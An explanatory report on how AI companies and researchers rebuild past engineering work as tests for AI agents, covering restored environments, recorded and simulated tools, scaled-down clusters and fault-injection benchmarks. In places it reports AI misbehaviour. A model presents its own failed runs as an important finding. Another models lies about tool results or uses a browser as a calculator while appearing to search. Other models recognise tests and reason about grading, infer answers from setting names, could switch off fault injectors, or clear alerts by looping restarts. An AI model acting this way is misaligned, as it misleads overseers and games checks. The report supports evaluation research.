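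In April OpenAI also grouped the bugs by how long an experienced researcher would originally have needed, using what it called very rough estimates. For this analysis, a model passed if it gave any help that would have let the researcher make progress again, including a partial explanation of the cause. Models were less reliable on the longer problems, probably because these are harder, but missing material may also contribute. A two-day investigation uses more logs, tools and conversations than a two-hour one, so a restored copy is more likely to lack something important. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would need to know how long researchers take in the restored environment, where they can't ask a colleague or start another run.

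### Why saved logs are easier to restore than a running job

OpenAI says it is interested in debugging because many debugging tasks involve searching through a lot of information but "do not require novel infrastructure". It therefore expects improvements in debugging to be an early sign of improvements in research ability. Not needing new infrastructure also makes debugging tasks easier to restore.

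An evaluator can copy a log exactly and read it without a password, cluster or old driver. Rerunning a training job requires the scheduler, accelerators, data, a working storage service and permission to use all of them. Each run also costs money, and the job may not fail the same way twice.

The engineer's night with the stalled job involved both kinds of work:

- She read the timeout message from rank 17. The log is enough to repeat this.
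- She checked the network near rank 17 and found nothing wrong. A model can repeat this only if somebody saved the network measurements from that night.
- She restarted the job, waited for it to hang and collected the call stacks. Repeating this needs 256 GPUs, unless the container includes the stacks she collected.
- She found the new library version through a chat thread. A saved copy of the thread is enough.

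Saved files can replace the cluster, but only for measurements that somebody made at the time. A model could not try a different and perhaps better approach, such as running the job with the previous version of the storage library. The saved files can also make the task too easy. The engineer's best decision that night was to collect call stacks from all ranks. If the container has a folder of those call stacks, the model doesn't have to make that decision itself.

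An evaluator can reduce this second problem by saving much more than the engineer used, including measurements that turned out to be irrelevant. The model then has to choose where to look, as she did. This is practical only if the company routinely collects such data.

Epoch AI has built a test, InnovationEval, in which agents do launch experiments. The AI system must discover a machine-learning method as good as one from a recent paper that it has not seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The first version uses a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Because the starting point was a published paper, Epoch AI did not have to restore a company's internal systems. An old work item that involves training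 would have the same running costs and would also need that restoration.

OpenAI's tests have moved in a similar direction. In April 2026, three of its four self-improvement tests (Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A and the debugging evaluation) used internal engineering or research work. Since July, only one of the five tests, the debugging evaluation, has used problems that staff had already solved. In three others, the agent trains models on problems that need no old internal environment, and in two of these it has a single GPU. In the fifth, it writes fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI made the change to get more realistic tasks that run from start to finish, and did not give the difficulty of restoration as a general reason. But when a company wants an agent to run experiments, setting up a new problem is usually easier than restoring an old one.

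### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI's descriptions of these tests are a few paragraphs long and leave out most of what another evaluator would need to judge how closely the environments match the originals.

The largest gap is that OpenAI doesn't explain what happens when an agent in Monorepo-Bench needs an internal service. An OpenAI engineer presumably uses tools such as code search, shared storage and an automated build service. The task is harder than the original if the service is missing, but an agent that can use the current version may find the solution there. Meta could not roll back its own code search to avoid this.

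OpenAI does not describe the environment for the debugging evaluation beyond the bugs. It credits the newer models with being better at searching large codebases and inspecting experiments, so they must have access to code and some experimental records. It is unclear whether they can also run the code, and on what hardware. A model that can run a small test of its idea has a considerable advantage over one that can only read the code and records.

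OpenAI also does not report how many work items it considered and had to leave out. If it began with 100 bugs and could restore only 41, a score of 78% would cover only the bugs whose evidence fits into files, and nobody would know how the model would do on the other 59. If it could restore nearly all of them, the same score would be much more representative of its researchers' work. Meta kept 132 tasks from tens of thousands of diffs, which shows how large such losses can be, although most of its filters had other purposes.

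OpenAI has been more open about some other tests. It ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public benchmark on weaknesses in web applications, which it attributed to infrastructure problems in moving the benchmark to its own systems. For a retired test on protein design, OpenAI explained that some versions of a model had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a setting in the environment, which contained "single_true". If OpenAI also disclosed the number of unsolvable problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A and the main cause, readers could correct the old scores without learning anything about the problems themselves.

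### Epoch AI gives models the accounts of a new employee

Epoch AI avoids most restoration work by testing models on tasks that its staff still do regularly. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model received roughly the background information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

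This set-up uses current tools in place of old ones. The model can work with real documents and spreadsheets, and Epoch AI does not have to imitate Google's services. The separate account also limits the damage if the model deletes or changes something. Evaluators could do the same for similar past work, but they would have to make sure the finished result is not in the account or on the web. This is a particular risk for an organisation that publishes most of its work.

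Epoch AI grades the results against a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They still consider this a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The debugging evaluation's 78.05% measures something different, probably the share of whole problems solved. A model could meet most of the requirements on every Epoch AI task without completing any of them to the required standard.

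In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failed runs as an important finding about the models' abilities. This resembles the fault in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, where an evaluator could mistake failures caused by a broken environment for evidence of low ability.

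Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart task, because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. Removing such tasks is sensible for a test meant to find what models can't yet do, but it lowers the average, so scores could stay flat between rounds even if models improved. In November Epoch AI tested six models again, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for employees, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

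Live accounts suit Epoch AI's tasks because much of the work happens in ordinary office software, where new accounts cost little and mistakes are easy to contain. An AI company can't as easily give an untested model access to its real job scheduler or the storage service behind a training run. If a past task needs one of those, the evaluator has to provide a substitute that responds to the model's requests.

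## Simulation experiments: standing in for services that cannot be restored

Some old tasks need a service that the evaluator can't restore, or one that is too risky to open to an untested model. A stand-in service then has to answer the model's requests. The simplest stand-ins return fixed text, and the most elaborate use a second language model to generate replies.

One code-search query shows where each of them fails. In the invented case of the stalled training job, suppose the storage library used to raise an error called `ReadTimeout` and now raises `SlowReadError`. The engineer searched the company's code for `ReadTimeout` and found the line where the data loader catches it. An AI system that redoes her work searches for `SlowReadError` instead. On the night of the incident, this search would have returned only the line in the storage library that raises the new error, and a good engineer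 would notice that nothing catches it.

### Fixed mocks and recorded replies

A mock, such as the fake storage client in the engineer's test, returns replies that a programmer wrote in advance. Mocks suit such tests because the programmer knows which calls the code will make, but nobody knows in advance what an agent will search for. If a mock of code search always returns "no results", the agent will probably conclude that it has the wrong name for the error.

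A recording stores real requests with their replies and repeats a reply when the same request is made again. The recording of the engineer's night has a reply for `ReadTimeout` but none for `SlowReadError`, so the evaluator must decide what the AI system gets for that request. An error message is safer, because the AI system can then try another way. An empty list of results would be false information about the code.

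*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces such gaps by recording the replies to far more queries than one engineer would make. It has 754 faults, which the team caused in a real cluster running two sample applications. Once a fault had taken effect, they ran 12 diagnostic tools with every valid argument they could derive from the case, such as each service, machine and source file. They stored an average of 599 replies per fault for the smaller application and 1,708 for the larger one, which take up only 3.5 and 8.8 MiB. An AI system can investigate in any order, and gets an error or an empty result if it requests something that was not recorded. The team kept a fault only if the stored replies contained all the facts needed for the diagnosis. A check like this might have caught the unsolvable problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

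Recordings also make comparisons between AI systems fairer. Wang and colleagues point out that the same fault can differ in severity, duration and reach each time someone triggers it in a live cluster, so two systems might face different problems.

The method depends on tools that accept a limited number of different requests. A program can fetch the recent logs of every service, but it can't run every possible code search. Stored replies also never change, so an AI system can't test whether a repair works.

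Missing replies from a web service may be impossible to collect later. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) retested the public web services that an older benchmark relies on, and only 44.4% of the calls still succeeded. Their system first looks for a stored reply, then tries the live service, and if that fails, has a language model simulate a reply. It stores every new reply so that AI systems tested later get the same answer to the same request. This keeps the test consistent, but if the language model simulates a wrong reply, every system that later makes the same request will get that wrong reply too.

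Recordings of people have similar limits. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), new coding agents redo programmers' recorded sessions, while a language model plays the programmer. The simulated programmer asks only for what the real one asked for, even where the new agent's work might have led the real one to ask for something else.

### Self-hosted copies and their data

A self-hosted copy is a working program with its own data. For code search, the evaluator could run a search program inside the restored environment and index the old commit. A search for `SlowReadError` would return the correct line if the index included the storage team's code, but would find nothing if it covered only the training team's repository.

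*MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark with simulated personal applications, treats missing data as a critical problem, because a stand-in with correct logic can still fail if it lacks, for example, a particular user ID. Before comparing stand-ins with the real services, the team inferred from each recorded call what data the service must have held and loaded it into the stand-in. The stand-ins then reproduced the services' specific error codes, while a simpler simulator gave generic messages. Generic messages would not work for the data-loader task, because its bug depends on which error the library raises.

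Good copies of services usually take a lot of manual work. According to *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025), this is why they are more common in evaluation than in training.

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much can depend on data outside the repository. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, saved snapshots of complete sandboxes, including the running programs, while a coding agent worked in them. Graviet works for Daytona, a company that sells such sandboxes, and the experiment used its product. In one task, which the two researchers built themselves, the agent's progress was in a SQLite database that Git did not track. They saved the sandbox partway through and gave new agents three different starting points:

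| Starting point | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The original state of the task | 0 of 5 |
| The original state plus the saved code changes | 0 of 5 |
| The full snapshot | 4 of 5 |

The result supports saving a service's data, but not necessarily its memory. SQLite keeps a database in an ordinary file, so copying the disk might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test that.

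The experiment's main result was negative. On five existing Terminal-Bench tasks, fresh attempts succeeded in 17 of 25 cases, while a search that continued from snapshots succeeded in only 6 with the same total budget. Agents continuing from a snapshot had to learn how the project worked and what the previous agent had been trying to do, and some kept building on its mistakes. In one case where all the useful progress was in files, agents that started with just the saved code changes or replayed commands succeeded every time. Graviet and Shah used a single inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may cope better. Still, an AI system starting from a saved machine mid-incident would face the same handover problem unless the request describes what the engineer had already done.

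An evaluator can use a recording to check a self-hosted copy. *Trace2Eval* (2026) rebuilds workspaces from records of coding sessions, runs the original tool calls again in order and compares the results with the recorded ones. Where they differ, agents repair the files or the environment and repeat the run. This method checks only the tool calls made in the original session. If the storage library no longer mentions `ReadTimeout`, the engineer's search for it gives the same result whether or not the index includes the library. A copy whose index omits the library would therefore pass the check but fail on a search for `SlowReadError`.

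### Read-only access to the live service

An evaluator can also give the AI system read-only access to the live service. This saves the work of building a copy, and the replies are real, but they reflect the service as it is now. A search for `SlowReadError` would now find both the storage library and the engineer's fix, which catches the error.

Rondon and colleagues avoided this at Google by limiting code search to commits made before the real fix. Their agent had only a handful of commands and no general Linux command line, so it had few other ways to reach newer code. The method requires a search service that can return results as of a past date, which Jha and colleagues mostly lacked at Meta.

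A date limit is harder to enforce on the web, because a page with an old date may have new content. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives agents web tools with a cutoff date that the agents never see. Its developers tested the cutoff in several ways:

- The tools returned none of 1,100 items created after their cutoff dates.
- A check of the content found newer or undatable material in 3 of 300 search sessions for research papers and 1 of 300 for code libraries.
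- A model used the tools to forecast 150 questions from the prediction market Polymarket whose outcomes were already known. It did as well as the market price at the cutoff. With a search that only filtered by publication date, it beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error.

The forecasting test is especially useful because a model that suddenly beats the market probably had access to later information. The order of the search results still leaked a little information, since it slightly favoured papers and packages that became prominent after the cutoff. A company's code search could cause a similar leak if it ranks files by how often people open them.

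Changes in live data can also make the stored solution wrong, as *TimeWarp* (2026) points out for tests on the live web. If the task is to find which jobs still use the old storage library, the correct answer may be different next week.

### Tool simulators and the data behind their replies

A tool simulator is a language model that writes the reply a tool call would have returned. It can respond to any request, including the search for `SlowReadError`. But without access to the code, it might list the storage library and two or three files that catch the error, because that is what such a search would return in most codebases. The AI system would then have good reason to drop the correct explanation.

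Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how often simulators are right. They gave a language model the complete data of a small service, the program code of one of its tools and a call to that tool. The model had to predict both the reply and the changes to the data. Liu and colleagues got the correct answers for 400 such calls by running the code. GPT-5.4 had these results:

| Changes to the data | Calls | Reply exactly right | Resulting data right |
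|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 71% | 100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 80% | 40% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 75% | 17.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 74% | 26% |

For calls that changed something, GPT-5.4 got the reply right in 75.7% of cases but the resulting data right in only 22.7%. When the reply is right but the data is wrong, an AI system can't notice the error at first. It might cancel a job and get the correct confirmation, then find several calls later that the job is still in the queue.

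The standard is strict, because one wrong field makes the whole prediction wrong. Some fields contain the current time, which a model can't know without running the code. Liu and colleagues also tested the models without their reasoning modes, and newer models probably do better. But simulating a tool in a restored environment is often harder than this test, since the simulator may have neither the tool's code nor the complete data.

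### OpenAI's simulation of 120,000 coding sessions

OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by giving a tool simulator as much real material as possible. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method called Deployment Simulation for estimating how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. The method takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last response and has the new model write a new one. Automatic graders then count misbehaviour, such as lying about the results of a tool.

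The researchers first tried this on ChatGPT conversations. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. For example, they predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while appearing to run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

Coding agents depend even more on their environment, because one session can include hundreds of tool calls. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore simulated the tools for about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They chose the sessions at random from those for which they had the full state of the code.

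GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each session, meaning everything the agent did after the user's last message, and GPT-5.4 now acted as the tool simulator. The simulator had four aids:

- It could read the original session. If GPT-5.5 made the same call as GPT-5.4 had, the simulator could repeat the reply, including failures such as a lost connection. This helped less when GPT-5.5 took a very different path.
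- It had the codebase at the matching commit, with untracked files, in a container. It could run commands there and return the real output, provided they needed no network access or outside data.
- It could query a database of tool calls and replies from other sessions to learn what a tool's replies normally look like.
- It had read-only access to network services, so it could find out what a request would probably have returned.

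For the `SlowReadError` query, the codebase would help the simulator most. If the old files included the storage library, the simulator could search them and return the one correct line. The database would help it format the reply, and the live search service might reveal the fix.

The researchers then tested how realistic the results were by giving a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a session and two versions of the last turn in random order. The discriminator had to pick the real one. Over eight rounds, agents improved the simulator's prompt and the discriminator's prompt in turn. The discriminator mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. Each aid appeared to help on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

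The researchers also had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions in simulation. If the simulation is good, the rate of misbehaviour should be the same as in the original sessions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the two rates matched, "just about, within error bars".

### Why a realistic reply may be wrong

The improvement from 11.6% to 49.5% is substantial, and the lower figure shows that the discriminator could detect a poor simulation. But differences may remain even with a score near 50%. The discriminator and the simulator used the same model, so they may miss the same mistakes. The two versions also came from different agents. If GPT-5.5's work looked more natural than GPT-5.4's, that could have offset flaws in the simulated replies.

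The test was also easier than rerunning a whole task, because everything before the last turn was real. An AI system that redoes an old work item starts at the beginning, and its early errors can affect everything that follows.

The biggest limitation for an evaluator is that the discriminator judged whether a session looked real, and a realistic reply can still be false. Suppose nobody saved the call stacks from the stalled job, and an AI system asks for the stack of rank 203. The most realistic reply shows the rank waiting in the collective operation, because 255 of the 256 real stacks looked like that. A discriminator would have no basis for rejecting it. But rank 203 was the one stuck in the data loader, so this reply makes the task almost impossible to solve.

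Such errors matter less for Deployment Simulation's original purpose. A model that tends to lie about its results will probably lie about as often after a false call stack as after a true one, and some errors will cancel out over 120,000 sessions. But in a test with 41 bugs, such as OpenAI's debugging evaluation, one false reply at the decisive point can change the score by 2.4 percentage points.

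A simulator can also make a task too easy if it is given the whole original session, which includes the solution. When an AI system searches for something vague, such as "storage errors", the simulator might rank the data loader first because the original engineer found the fault there. An evaluator could reduce this risk by giving the simulator only the original tool calls and replies, without the diagnosis or the fix.

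*Gecko* (2026) provides some evidence about how simulation affects scoring. A language model judged whether agents had completed a set of tool-use tasks. It recognised 96.7% of the successes when the agents used real tools and 91.3% when they used simulated ones, so simulation made it miss about one more success in twenty. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases. However, these tasks were far simpler than finding a fault in a cluster.

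For a coding task, the evaluator can avoid part of the problem by running the final tests on the real code and using the simulator only for the tools the AI system consults while it works. A diagnosis has no such test, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the simulator's replies were good enough. On Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the supporting evidence in 33.1% of the cases for one application and 29.4% for the other. It may have guessed from typical symptoms. To measure how well the AI system investigates, the evaluator should also check which facts it found and whether they came from saved records or the simulator.

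### How models recognise restored tasks as tests

A restored task can look like a test even if every reply is accurate. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the records of its own runs in a new conversation and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. They also used a monitor to look for passages where the model reasoned about how someone might check or grade its work.

| Source of the runs | Classed as evaluations | Reasoning about checks or grading |
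|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Monorepo-Bench | 99.51% | 16.91% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.06% |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 98.89% | 0.84% |

GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it wrongly classed as evaluations came from users trying out the model or wanting help with school assignments.

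OpenAI describes SWE-bench and Monorepo-Bench as "composed primarily of synthetic examples". This is surprising, because SWE-bench uses real problem reports and Monorepo-Bench appears to come from real pull requests. However, the way the tasks are presented is partly artificial, since people wrote the prompts and hints for Monorepo-Bench and a harness normally adds its own instructions.

The table probably exaggerates the difference for coding work. The real conversations come only from ChatGPT and exclude Codex, so GPT-5.2 was comparing coding tasks with ordinary chats. A precise request to change several files may look unusual in a chat but normal in a coding session. Comparing Monorepo-Bench with real Codex sessions would be more informative.

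A model that can recognise a test afterwards may not have thought about it during the task. In the Monorepo-Bench runs, the researchers found no case where the model wrote that somebody was testing its alignment. They rated the average influence of its thoughts about checks or grading at 6.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. Recognition may therefore have little effect on a score for solving tasks, although a model that expects hidden tests might write code to satisfy them and neglect the request. Recognition is a more serious problem when an evaluator wants to know how honestly or cautiously a model normally works.

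A simulation based on real work can still look like a test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, took the first user message from 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model simulate the rest of the environment. To make the simulation more realistic, the team either had the tested model criticise each simulated step so that the simulator could revise it, or ran the tested model inside the real Claude Code harness. The tested model then compared each re-creation with the original session. Even with the better method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the re-creation more realistic less than 20% of the time.

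OpenAI's 49.5% is much higher, probably in large part because its simulator had the code and the original session and only had to cover the last turn. The simulator in the Claude Code experiment had to build a whole session from one message. The models and judges also differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

An evaluator who restores a company's old work items usually has the repository, and so is closer to OpenAI's position. The evaluator can easily remove many of the remaining signs of a test by keeping the developer's wording, as Meta does, running the AI system in the harness that staff normally use, and letting it edit the project's real files instead of asking for a `solution.py`.

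## Scaled-down reproductions of data, accelerators and clusters

An evaluator usually has to reproduce a large training job at a smaller scale, because a stand-in service can answer an AI system's requests but can't supply 256 GPUs or the dataset that the job read.

The data may have changed since the job ran, because staff keep editing large datasets to remove duplicates, filter out bad pages and add new sources. The company may also have to delete data from old copies when a licence ends or a person asks for their data to be removed. Other data is restricted to certain staff, so an evaluator can't simply give it to an untested model. For each run, a company can save a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. The manifest takes little space and later shows exactly which files are missing. An exact rerun also needs the order in which the job read its examples, which can depend on the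 random seed and the number of ranks.

The cluster has usually changed as well. Companies replace GPUs and drivers, and old software may not run on the new ones. The load on the cluster was also unique. If the storage service was slow at a certain minute because of what hundreds of other jobs were reading, nobody can make those jobs read the same files again with the same timing.

Even if everything still exists, a full rerun may cost as much as the original. Suppose the stalled training job takes six hours to reach the hang. One attempt on its 256 GPUs would then use 1,536 GPU-hours and cost about $3,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Giving five AI systems three attempts each would cost about $46,000 for this one task. The same attempts on a job with 3,072 GPUs, like the one in *EROICA*, would cost twelve times as much.

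### How different hardware changes the numbers

A rerun on different hardware may not produce the same numbers. Computers store fractions with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. If the program starts with 1 and 0.0016, the sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and how it splits them depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and how many requests they process together.

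Yuan and colleagues gave four language models the same questions on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so in theory every set-up should have produced the same answers. But one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 percentage point. Most of the variation disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

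For example, on one set-up the model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have" instead, and the rest of the answer was different.

This experiment tested finished models, but training has the same weakness. The ranks add up their results after every step, and each later step builds on that sum. If an evaluator reruns an old job on 64 GPUs of a newer type, its measurements will drift from the original ones. The drift wouldn't matter for the stuck data loader, but if the work item was to explain a sudden rise in the training error at step 40,000, the rise might come at a different step or not at all. A test that requires the old result to the last digit could also reject a correct fix, so the evaluator should accept a range of results, which a few runs with different random seeds can help set.

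*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a way to get bit-identical results from different types of GPU by using only arithmetic that follows a common rounding standard. The method is for running trained models, so it would help an evaluator repeat an old model test but not an old training run.

### A fault that strikes once per 1,000 node-hours

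Some faults are so rare that they appear only on a large cluster. Suppose a fault occurs on average once per 1,000 node-hours, where a node is one machine. If the rate is constant and the nodes are independent, the chance of at least one fault on *N* nodes in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*Nt*/1,000).

| Nodes | Node-hours in an eight-hour run | Chance that the fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,096 | 98% |
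| 32 | 256 | 23% |
| 8 | 64 | 6% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.8% |

This fault appears almost every working day on an engineer's 512 nodes. An evaluator with one node would have to run it for 171 days to have the same chance of seeing the fault as the engineer has in one working day.

The difference also affects grading. If the test is whether training runs for eight hours without a failure, an empty patch would pass 99.2% of the time on one node and 1.7% on 512 nodes.

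Real faults often break the formula's assumptions. A network that overloads only when 400 nodes send data together will never overload with one node, however long the test lasts. If one machine with a damaged cable causes most of the failures, the average rate doesn't apply to the other machines. Faults can also come in groups, as when a storage failure stops many nodes at once. A run is then more likely to have no faults than the formula predicts.

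*DDBench* (2026), a benchmark on debugging distributed systems, criticizes code-repair benchmarks for excluding bugs that need several machines or an unlucky order of events. Their tests run in a sandbox, which rules out such bugs, and tests that must give the same result every time exclude them almost by definition.

### What each substitute loses

| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses |
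|---|---|---|
| Data sample | The file format and most of the code that reads it | Rare bad records, and problems caused by the volume of data |
| Smaller model | The basic training code | Memory shortages, the division of a model among many GPUs, and instabilities that appear only in large models |
| Saved logs and metrics | Measurements from the real incident | Any measurement that nobody made at the time |
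| Simulator driven by a cluster trace | The old queue of jobs and the scheduler's rules | The programs that the jobs ran |
| Fault injected into a live test cluster | A running system that the AI system can examine and repair | The original scale, load and history |

Repairing one of these losses can distort the task in another way. Suppose one damaged record among a billion crashes the data loader. A random 1% sample has only a 1% chance of containing it. The evaluator can add the record on purpose, but the AI system then has only ten million records to search, and the crash probably comes much sooner.

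### The size limits in OpenAI's tests

Resources strongly shape a test even when there is no old internal environment to restore, as OpenAI's published limits show. Two of the tests OpenAI used in December 2025 were reduced versions of larger benchmarks. MLE-bench has 75 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, and OpenAI used 30 that each needed less than 50 GB and less than 10 hours. In PaperBench, an agent must reproduce 20 AI research papers from scratch, and OpenAI used 10 that each needed less than 10 GB of outside data.

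In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tests that involve training language models are smaller still. In the NanoGPT test, the agent gets one Nvidia H100 GPU and has to train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. PostTrainBench Lite gives the agent one H100 and five hours, half the time allowed in the full version, to improve an existing model with at most about 4 billion parameters. It has 12 combinations of model and target, so testing an agent once on all of them takes at most 60 GPU-hours, which the stalled job would use in 14 minutes.

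OpenAI warns that the NanoGPT test "does not demonstrate the ability to design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". With one GPU, no rank can wait for another and no network between machines can fail. A small task also gives quick feedback, so an agent can train a model many times in one session and learn by trial and error. An engineer responsible for a run of several months can't restart it to test every idea. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill at tuning training code but weak evidence of skill at the work that makes large runs difficult.

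### Replaying a cluster's queue in a simulator

Work on scheduling is easier to scale down. A cluster trace records when each job arrived, how many GPUs it requested and how long it ran. A simulator uses the trace to calculate when each job would have started under a given set of scheduling rules. It can process months of jobs on one ordinary computer.

In this invented example, an engineer once changed the scheduler of a cluster with eight GPUs, and the trace contains three jobs:

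| Job | Arrival | GPUs | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0:00 | 6 | 4 hours |
| B | 0:10 | 8 | 1 hour |
| C | 0:20 | 2 | 3 hours |

The old scheduler starts jobs strictly in order of arrival. Job A runs until 4:00, job B runs from 4:00 to 5:00, and job C waits until 5:00. The engineer's change lets a small job use idle GPUs if it will finish before the next job in the queue can start. Job C now runs from 0:20 to 3:20, and job B still starts at 4:00. An evaluator can remove the change, ask an AI system to shorten the waiting times, and grade the result with the simulator.

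In the simulator, C always takes three hours. On a real cluster, C might compete with A for the network and take 3 hours and 50 minutes, finishing at 4:10 and delaying B, so the new rule could be worse than it looks. People also submit different jobs when queues are shorter, and an old trace can't include those. This kind of simulator can't help with the stuck data loader because it doesn't run any of the jobs' code.

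### Faults injected into a live test cluster

Another option is to build a small working system and break it on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. Chen, Shetty and colleagues (2025), who built the test framework AIOpsLab, first considered recording and replaying old cloud incidents. In their conference slides, they describe this as an idea that "does not work" and list challenges including changing user traffic, the variety of cloud systems and companies keeping their incident data private.

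AIOpsLab runs a real application on Kubernetes, a program that runs containers on a group of machines. One application imitates a social network and has 28 services that call each other. A traffic generator sends it user requests while a fault generator introduces a fault. The agent can read logs and measurements and run commands. Its task is to detect, locate, explain or repair the fault. After a repair, the evaluator checks the whole system, because the agent may have damaged another part.

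An early version of *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) separates faults that only create symptoms from faults with a cause that an agent can find. Stopping a service, for example, creates a symptom with no underlying cause to find. Revoking an administrator's access to a hotel application's location database causes errors in another service, and the agent has to trace them back to the missing permission.

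*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to 102 scenarios in site reliability engineering (keeping services running), security compliance and cost control. Agents resolved only 11.4% of the reliability scenarios. The best agent in AIOpsLab got 59.3% of its tasks right, but some of those tasks only required it to say whether anything was wrong.

Both benchmarks have weaknesses that affect their scores. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fault injectors in both run as visible programs that an agent can find and switch off. It also cites a finding that restarting services in a loop clears the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect.

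SREGym hides its injectors. Some of its 90 problems combine several events to produce a failure that continues after its trigger is gone. In one, services wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retry up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time makes the requests time out together, and the retries then keep the system overloaded. SREGym can also add short, harmless disturbances, which lowered every agent's rate of correct diagnoses. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible fault they saw.

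The agents did much worse on SREGym's new types of failure than on problems from the older benchmarks. Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the older problems but only 28.2% of the new ones. All three of the stronger agents did worse on the new problems, but there were only 13 of these, with three runs each. With disturbances added, Claude Code's rate on the new problems rose to 48.7%, which suggests that chance has a large effect.

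One new problem imitates a failing disk by making some read operations on a machine return errors. In three runs each, Claude Code and Stratus, an agent built for such incidents, blamed the application and never examined the disk. But an injected fault may be realistic only at the level where it was injected. If only the reads fail, the disk's health report could look normal, and an agent that checked it might wrongly rule out the disk.

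### Checking whether a repair lasts

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) uses larger applications, including a shop system, business software and a chat program with 45 services. After the agent finishes, the evaluator keeps sending traffic for three minutes and measures errors and delays. It then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent has not damaged data or changed anything outside its task. The reference solution must pass all these checks, and doing nothing must fail them.

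These checks change the results of many runs. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of these passed. In 340 of the failures, the agent stayed within its limits but the service had not recovered, often because a backlog or damaged records remained. A test that only compared the agent's actions with the reference solution would have counted these failures as successes.

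| Benchmark | Material | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab, 2025 | Live applications, four types of task | 59.3% of tasks |
| ITBench, 2025 | 102 scenarios in three areas | 11.4% of reliability scenarios |
| SREGym, May 2026 | 90 live problems | 60.7% diagnosed and repaired, or 53.7% with disturbances |
| Incident-Arena, autumn 2026 | 20 live tasks | 64.3% repaired |

The newer results come from much stronger models and from different tasks, so the table doesn't show how fast agents have improved.

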